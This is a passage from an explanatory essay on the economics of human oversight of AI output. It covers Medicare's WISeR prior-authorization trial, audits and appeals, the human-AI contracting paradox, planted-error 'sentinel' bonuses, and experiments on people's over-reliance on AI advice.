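Much of the further evidence of delay comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). Companies are supposed to decide within three days, but one request went unanswered for 83, according to Terzo. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about problems such as backlogs, missing letters and questionable patterns of denials. The New Jersey company,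 Genzeon, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. It accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes.

Sixteen hospitals in Washington told their state association that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. CMS's letters make the complaint credible, even though hospitals have their own reasons to dislike prior authorization. But Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

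Accounts of the number of refusals differ widely. EFF writes that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months and that one of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more than it approved. Terzo, also citing the released records, reports 5,944 refusals by two companies. Even if the higher number is right, the refusals may have been correct, because CMS chose these services for being prone to waste.

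The savings may be modest at first because refusing requests doesn't lower prices. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* finds that most of the spending on WISeR services goes to skin substitutes, whose growth in spending is largely due to rising prices.

Congress could still end the WISeR trial. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a proposal to repeal it, while a House committee approved a bill that would cut off its funding. The temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on 11 December 2026.

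### Paying for patients' health instead

Other Medicare programmes tie payment to what happens to patients. The *CMS Payment Model Navigator* describes one called TEAM, which makes selected hospitals accountable for the cost and quality of care. ACCESS, which CMS announced in December 2025, is more like WISeR because it also involves technology companies. These companies earn their full payment for managing a chronic condition only if enough patients reach targets such as lower blood pressure.

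If AI wrongly recommends against a treatment and the patient gets worse, a WISeR company can still keep its 25%. A company whose pay depends on patients' health may lose money, even if the patient never learns of the mistake. Its interests are closer to the patient's, so it has more reason to check the AI's recommendations, at least for harms that appear while it is responsible for the care.

But patients' health is a noisy measure of how carefully professionals work. Suppose 10% of a hospital's surgical patients normally have complications, and careless use of AI raises this to 11%. Among 100 patients, that is one extra complication, while chance often moves the total by three in either direction. Detecting the difference would take thousands of patients.

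The payer also has to adjust for how sick the patients were at the start, which requires their diagnoses. RISE's trade article *From pilots to paychecks* says that lasting success in LEAD, another programme that makes doctors' groups responsible for costs, will depend on "accurate diagnosis capture". A group that records more illness can look better at treating it. Payment for outcomes could therefore reduce wrongful refusals while giving doctors in traditional Medicare the same reason private insurers have to record doubtful diagnoses.

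### What audits and appeals reveal

A patient whose request is denied gets a letter explaining why, but the letter doesn't show how long the clinician spent on the file or how often the same reviewer denies similar requests. In *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (2026), Sara Raza and colleagues call for more openness about how AI tools approve and deny claims.

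Even members of Congress have had trouble getting basic figures on WISeR. In a letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS how many requests the companies approve, refuse and dismiss, how long they take, and how often anyone appeals. When a reporter put similar questions to the companies for Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, two referred the reporter to CMS.

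An appeal can reveal more about one case because somebody has to look at the file again. Appeals can also expose a pattern if the agency publishes the results by company and service. A company that loses 80% of its appeals on nerve stimulators and 20% on injections probably has a problem with how it reviews nerve stimulator requests. But appeals can't reveal wrong approvals, which nobody contests, or wrong denials that patients accept.

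An audit of randomly chosen decisions can reveal both. If CMS had independent doctors reread 200 refusals from each company, it would expect to find about 10 mistakes at a company that is wrong 5% of the time and 40 at one that is wrong 20% of the time. In the earlier example, careful review saves the company money only if it expects a penalty of more than about $294 for each wrong refusal. If auditors reread one refusal in 50 and fined the company only for the mistakes they found, each fine would have to be about $14,700. They could instead use the sample to estimate the total number of wrong refusals and charge $294 for each.

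Audits matter even more for catching unsupported diagnoses than for catching wrongful denials. A patient who loses treatment has a reason to complain, but one who is given an unsupported diagnosis of heart failure may never hear about it. The insurer collects the extra money from Medicare, and the patient gets no bill and has nothing to appeal. Finding the error requires comparing the diagnosis with the medical record, which the patient usually doesn't know to do.

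## Paying for the checking itself: why rewards for accuracy fail and planted errors may work

Under all the fees compared so far, professionals get paid for hours, documents, patients or results, and they check the AI's work if it pays to. A client or employer could try to reward the checking itself. The most obvious way is to pay for correct answers, since people who check an AI system's output will be right more often than people who don't. This works while the AI makes plenty of mistakes, but it becomes very expensive once mistakes are rare.

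### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school described this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises the argument. Reviewing almost always correct output still takes effort, and the pay needed to keep people reviewing it rises sharply as the AI improves. A company may therefore delay adopting a better AI system, run it without human review, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert, even if the better system with a careful reviewer would give the best results.

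Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) studied a related trade-off in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An AI system's decision may be closer to what the organisation wants, but the organisation also needs to give its people a reason to learn about the problem.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result. In its model, the AI makes an error with probability *p*. A person chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1, bears a cost *c*(*e*), and catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). Each extra unit of effort raises *q* by less than the last and raises *c* by at least as much. The final output is correct with probability 1 − *p* × (1 − *q*(*e*)).

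In the simplest case, the chance of catching an error equals the effort, and effort costs half of *e* squared. If the person earns a reward *R* for each correct output, the expected gain is:

*R* × (1 − *p* × (1 − *e*)) − *e*²/2

This is highest where *R* × *p* = *e*. To get an effort of 0.5, the payer must therefore offer a reward of 0.5 divided by the error rate.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct output | Average payment per task | Minimum for any single accuracy-based rule |
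|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 1.15 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 1.73 |

The effort costs the person only 0.125 in every row. At an error rate of 0.1%, somebody who submits the AI's output unread is right 99.9% of the time and earns 499.50 on average. Effort raises that average by 0.25. Nearly all of the payer's money goes to answers that would have been right anyway.

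### What the theorems assume

Yin and colleagues show that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs and the person doesn't mind risk, the average payment must be at least a constant divided by *p*. Checking only a random sample of the outputs doesn't help, because the AI will be right on most of the sample.

Their general theorem covers any payment that depends only on accuracy and never falls when accuracy rises, including bonuses for reaching a target and comparisons with another worker's answers. The minimum payment then grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, as in the last column of the table. Each tenfold fall in errors adds the same amount to the minimum payment instead of multiplying it by ten, but the payment still grows without limit.

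The proof of this theorem requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. A payer who knows the error rate can do better. If the rate is 1%, the payer can offer a bonus of about 82 for a batch of 100 outputs with no errors. Effort of 0.5 is again the person's best choice, and the bonus costs about 0.50 per task on average. At 0.1%, a bonus of about 824 for 1,000 perfect outputs has the same average cost per task. However, the payer must find out whether all 1,000 are correct, and the person must accept losing the whole bonus because of one mistake.

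The model also rules out negative payments, or fines. Allowing them mostly removes the paradox. At an error rate of 0.1%, a fine of 500 for each error that gets through produces an effort of 0.5, and the person pays only 0.25 in fines on average. Base pay of 0.375 would cover both the fines and the effort. Fines resemble liability in the theory of credence goods and have the same weakness. This fine is 4,000 times the cost of the effort it encourages, so many people couldn't pay it, and somebody has to notice the error.

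All of these schemes assume that the payer eventually learns which outputs were correct, but the buyer of a credence good usually doesn't.

### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors that the payer already knows about. In these "sentinel tasks", a small share chosen at random, the payer makes sure the AI's output is wrong and pays a bonus to whoever corrects it. Someone who accepts the AI's output always fails a sentinel task but may pass an ordinary spot check.

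With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10 for each one caught, full effort would earn an average bonus of 0.5 per task. The person's best choice of effort equals the planting rate times the bonus, which is again 0.5. At that effort, the person catches half of the planted errors and the payer spends 0.25 per task on bonuses (5% times 50% times 10). The AI's own error rate doesn't affect the calculation.

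A law firm could use the same method with its lawyers. In the earlier example, a check takes $150 of a lawyer's time and catches 80% of errors. If the firm planted an invented case in 5% of drafts, a lawyer who checked every draft would find one in 4% of them, so a bonus of $3,750 per find would cover the time even without penalties. The bonus would cost the firm an average of $150 per draft, the same as the lawyer's time. Unlike a payment for recorded hours, it doesn't reward a lawyer who only claims to have checked.

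A bonus that large would give the lawyer a strong incentive to get the list of planted errors from whoever keeps it. The firm could instead plant errors in half of the drafts and pay $375 for each one the lawyer finds. The average bonus cost would stay the same, but someone would have to prepare ten times as many errors.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey data about Americans' views of the presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election, and on protein data. The task was to estimate an average or a ratio from AI predictions and a limited number of human labels. For equally precise results, their method cost roughly 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data.

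These savings depend on people behaving as the model assumes. The experiments used simulated workers, with a formula setting how much effort they made. In one variation, the workers made only 25% to 75% of the expected effort, and the scheme still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives. But it would take an experiment with people to find out whether a tired person keeps reading carefully for an occasional bonus.

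### What could go wrong

If people can recognise the planted errors, they can save their effort for those tasks. Yin and colleagues show that partial recognition only weakens the incentive, which depends on how likely people think it is that an ordinary-looking task contains a planted error. In their example, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4 if people put that chance at 4% instead of 5%, and to zero if they can always recognise the planted errors.

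The most convincing planted error is a real mistake that the AI made in the past and somebody corrected. But better AI leaves fewer of these to reuse. At an error rate of 0.1%, 100,000 tasks contain about 100 mistakes, and checkers with an effort level of 0.5 would catch about 50 of them. Planting errors in 5% of the next 100,000 tasks requires 5,000 errors. The firm would have to reuse old mistakes until everyone recognized them, or invent new ones.

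Invented mistakes are easier to make in quantity, but they may not resemble real ones. Yin and colleagues think this matters less in work like proofreading, where mistakes are hard to find but easy to fix, because even a somewhat artificial mistake makes people read. That argument is weaker if software can find the planted errors. A lawyer could run every draft through a program that looks up citations, collect the bonus for each invented case, and never notice that a real case doesn't support the argument. The firm would have to plant misused cases as well, which takes a lawyer's time.

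A missed planted error can also reach the client. With an effort of 0.5, people miss a planted error in 2.5% of all tasks and, if the AI's own error rate is 0.1%, miss a real one in 0.05%. The payer knows where the planted errors are and can remove them, but forgetting one in 50 of those people missed would double the number of errors that reach clients. In a hospital, I'd want the system to remove planted errors automatically before anyone could act on them.

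The hardest problem for a credence good is finding someone to run the test. In the model, the payer controls the AI and knows the right answers. Clients usually have neither advantage, because their lawyer or doctor chooses the software and sees its output first. A law firm can test its own staff, but a firm paid a flat fee has little reason to spend money on testing unless someone outside the firm checks whether it does.

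An outside party with access to the software is better placed to plant errors. An insurer that covers lawyers' mistakes could offer a lower premium to firms that let the software supplier plant errors and report the results. Medicare could arrange for the clinicians who review requests for WISeR companies to see recommendations it knows are wrong, and stop the resulting letters from going out. Like a regulator's inspection of an audit file, such a test can show that someone skipped a check even when the AI made no mistake of its own.

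### Sudden changes in how people work

People who can use AI decide whether to hand a job over to it, as well as whether to check its work. Huang and colleagues model both decisions, and the abrupt jumps in their basic model come from the decision to hand over the job.

In the main example, a worker succeeds 75% of the time alone and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker, so a worker who uses the AI without checking loses 1.4 on average but saves the effort of doing the job by hand. A worker who isn't good at spotting AI errors gains nothing by looking for them. This worker does the job by hand if the effort is worth 1.3, but gives it to the AI and doesn't check if the effort is worth 1.5. This small difference in effort reduces the success rate from 75% to 65%.

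When that happens, the employer loses 2.6 on average, because success is worth 26 more to the employer than failure. A better AI can cause the same kind of loss in more jobs. If the AI's success rate rose to 70%, a worker would lose only 0.7 by using it unchecked. Workers whose jobs take effort worth between 0.7 and 1.4 would then also stop doing them by hand, and their success rate would drop by five percentage points.

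In the basic model, among workers who already use the AI, checking falls gradually to zero as their ability to spot errors declines. In an extension, Huang and colleagues allow for short checks being almost useless, in which case checking can drop suddenly to zero. For example, reading half of a judgment may tell a lawyer very little about whether it supports the argument, so the lawyer might reasonably read all of it or none of it.

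Huang and colleagues also add a reward for checking that the employer can observe. It pays 0.2 for each unit of checking effort, which costs the worker 1. With this reward, more workers check, and AI makes results worse in fewer cases. The effect on any one worker can be modest. By their formulas, a good checker for whom the job takes effort worth 1.5 goes from catching 44% of the AI's errors to 50%. A worker who almost found checking worthwhile without the reward goes from catching none to about 11%.

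This reward is close to an hourly fee for checking and carries the same risk of false records. Training people to spot errors may be a better use of the employer's money. Huang and colleagues find that an employer can usually reach a given standard more cheaply by improving a worker's ability to check than by making the worker faster at the job itself.

They illustrate how to fit the model to real data using one clinician's results from a study of chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of 38 cases, compared with 39.5% with the AI's help and 36.8% for the AI alone. Each case took the clinician 173 seconds without the AI and 117 seconds with it. Too little checking would produce this combination of faster work and lower accuracy, but the drop in accuracy is only two cases, which could easily be chance.

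A worker may also check too little because of a mistaken belief about the AI. Qi and Wang (2026) show in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* that when people overestimate an AI system, making it larger can worsen their joint results over some range, because people reduce their effort faster than the AI improves. Correcting the belief then helps. The lawyer in the Walmart case, who thought his firm's tool could research and draft briefs by itself, would probably have benefited more from seeing the tool's error rate than from a bonus.

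### Does money make people check AI more?

Recent experiments have had mixed results. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong, and let participants decline to answer any of them.

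In one experiment with 812 people, some participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. Among those with access to the AI, these payments reduced average requests for its advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six and raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%. People without AI did better both with money at stake (33%) and without it (28%). The payments did not make people with AI more cautious. They declined to answer only 2% of questions, although declining was free and answering lost them money on average.

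When the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined 8% of questions instead of 2%. The effect was similar when the AI's answer appeared unprompted, as it often does in search engines and office software. Money helped a little in each version, but it never made people with AI as accurate as people without it.

Shaw and Nave found a larger effect with logic problems. Some of their 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When these people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people who received neither bonuses nor feedback. Everyone who was offered the money also got feedback, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the money. Professionals who sell credence goods rarely get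 such feedback.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tried to reward independent work. They start from the rule that a rational person accepts the AI's answer if its chance of being right is at least the person's own chance minus *λ*/(*γ* + *β*), where *λ* is the cost of working out the answer, *γ* the reward for being right and *β* the penalty for being wrong. If the effort is worth 1 penny, a correct answer earns 6 pence and there is no penalty, the person will accept the AI's answer even if it is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than their own.

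The study's 180 participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen to work out the answer themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for working it out, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images completed |
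|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus for all independent work | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The general bonus changed people's behavior far more than their results. Many chose to "solve" an image and then gave the same answer as the AI, and some admitted doing so for the bonus. This resembles billing for a check that nobody made. The targeted bonus worked better, raising accuracy from 50% to 57% on images where people tend to do better than the AI. But it also slowed people down, so they identified roughly 15 images correctly instead of 16 in the same amount of time.

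*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus didn't significantly improve the accuracy of paid raters, with or without help from an AI fact-checker. The raters judged whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate, and could earn the bonus, which equaled their hourly rate, by getting at least 80% right. With the bonus on offer, they seem to have spent longer on each sentence. When the AI fact-checker was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict still did worse than raters who worked alone. An earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher rewards reduced this kind of over-reliance. One possible reason for the difference is that raters who were getting about 70% right thought 80% was out of reach.

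In all of these experiments, the AI was wrong often enough that checking had a good chance of finding an error. It was wrong on about half of Shaw and Nave's problems and nearly all of Marcoccia and colleagues' questions. These conditions favor accuracy rewards, yet the results were still modest. If the paradox is right, the same rewards would have much less effect with an AI that errs once in a thousand tasks.

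### Translators who correct machines

Translation already has a market for checking. Agencies run a text through machine translation and pay a translator to correct it, a job known as post-editing. They may pay by the word or by the hour. Many clients can't read the language the text is translated into, so they can't judge the result.

Suppose a translator whose time is worth $30 an hour can skim a 1,000-word machine translation in 20 minutes or compare it properly with the original in an hour. At 3 cents a word, the job pays $30 either way, so skimming leaves a profit of $20 and proper comparison leaves none. A higher rate per word wouldn't change that $20 difference, and a translator paid by the hour could skim the text and still record a full hour.

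Paying for each correction gives professionals nothing for confirming that a sentence is right, which is most of the work when the AI makes few errors. It also rewards needless changes, such as a translator replacing "big" with "large".

Planted errors suit this market unusually well, because the agency runs the machine translation, can employ people who know both languages, and gets the text back before the client sees it. The agency could remove a "not" from one sentence in each text. If a proper comparison catches 90% of such errors and skimming catches 30%, a bonus of a little over $33 for finding the error makes up for the extra 40 minutes the comparison takes. The bonus would cost about $30 per text, so the agency could cut the basic fee from $30 to $10 and leave a careful translator with a $10 profit. The agency would pay $40 per text instead of $30, but the translator would probably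 have compared the text with the original rather than skimmed it.

The agency would still have to persuade clients to pay the extra $10 for a difference they can't see. It could publish the share of planted errors its translators catch, which would at least give clients a number to compare. But an agency could raise its number by planting only easy errors, so a trade body or large customer would need to choose the errors.

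### When a check isn't worth buying

Some checks cost too much because of the way the payer rewards them, while others wouldn't be worth making even at cost. Yin and colleagues' formulas can distinguish the two. Suppose a full check, which finds every error, takes $150 of the checker's time, and the payer can't fine anyone or reduce their basic pay. The table shows how large the loss from an error has to be for the check to be worthwhile.

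| AI error rate | A full check is worth its cost to the last minute | The payer gains from any reward for accuracy | The payer gains from buying a full check with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,000 | $27,000 | $6,000 |
| 1% | $30,000 | About $3 million | $60,000 |
| 0.1% | $300,000 | About $300 million | $600,000 |

When 1% of outputs contain errors, raising the reward for each correct output by $1 costs the payer about 99 cents per task for outputs that were already right. The raise produces so little extra effort that it prevents only one error in about 3 million tasks. If an error costs $1 million, a full check is well worth $150, but a payer who can only reward accuracy will buy no checking. Planted errors recover most of the value lost this way, before counting the cost of making them.

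When losses are smaller, the payer should often accept the errors. If the AI errs in 0.1% of tasks and an error costs $10,000, the ideal amount of checking is about 3% of full effort. That much checking takes 17 cents of time per task and prevents 33 cents of losses. Planting errors in 5% of tasks at $20 each would cost $1 per task, which is more than the checking could save. The payer would do better to skip the check and set aside $10 per task to compensate whoever the errors hurt, although clients who never discover their losses won't claim compensation.

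A low average error rate can also hide a group of tasks that are worth checking. Suppose the AI makes one error in 1,000 tasks, but nine out of ten errors occur in the 2% of tasks that are difficult for it. The error rate among those tasks is 4.5%, above the 1.9% at which the half-hour check of a legal brief becomes worthwhile. Drawing on Bastani and Cachon's work, Wharton similarly concludes that an AI system with predictable weaknesses is easier to oversee than one that is equally reliable at everything.

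The fact-checking study supports this approach. The AI alone judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, while people working without it judged 80.6% correctly, even after the researchers combined several people's answers. When people judged only the 280 of the 1,918 sentences where the AI was least confident, and the AI's verdict stood for the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%. Showing those people the AI's sources, without its verdict, raised it to 91.3%. This approach depends on the AI being less confident where it is more likely to be wrong. Where the AI was confident, it was more accurate than the people, so paying them to judge those sentences too would have added work and reduced accuracy.
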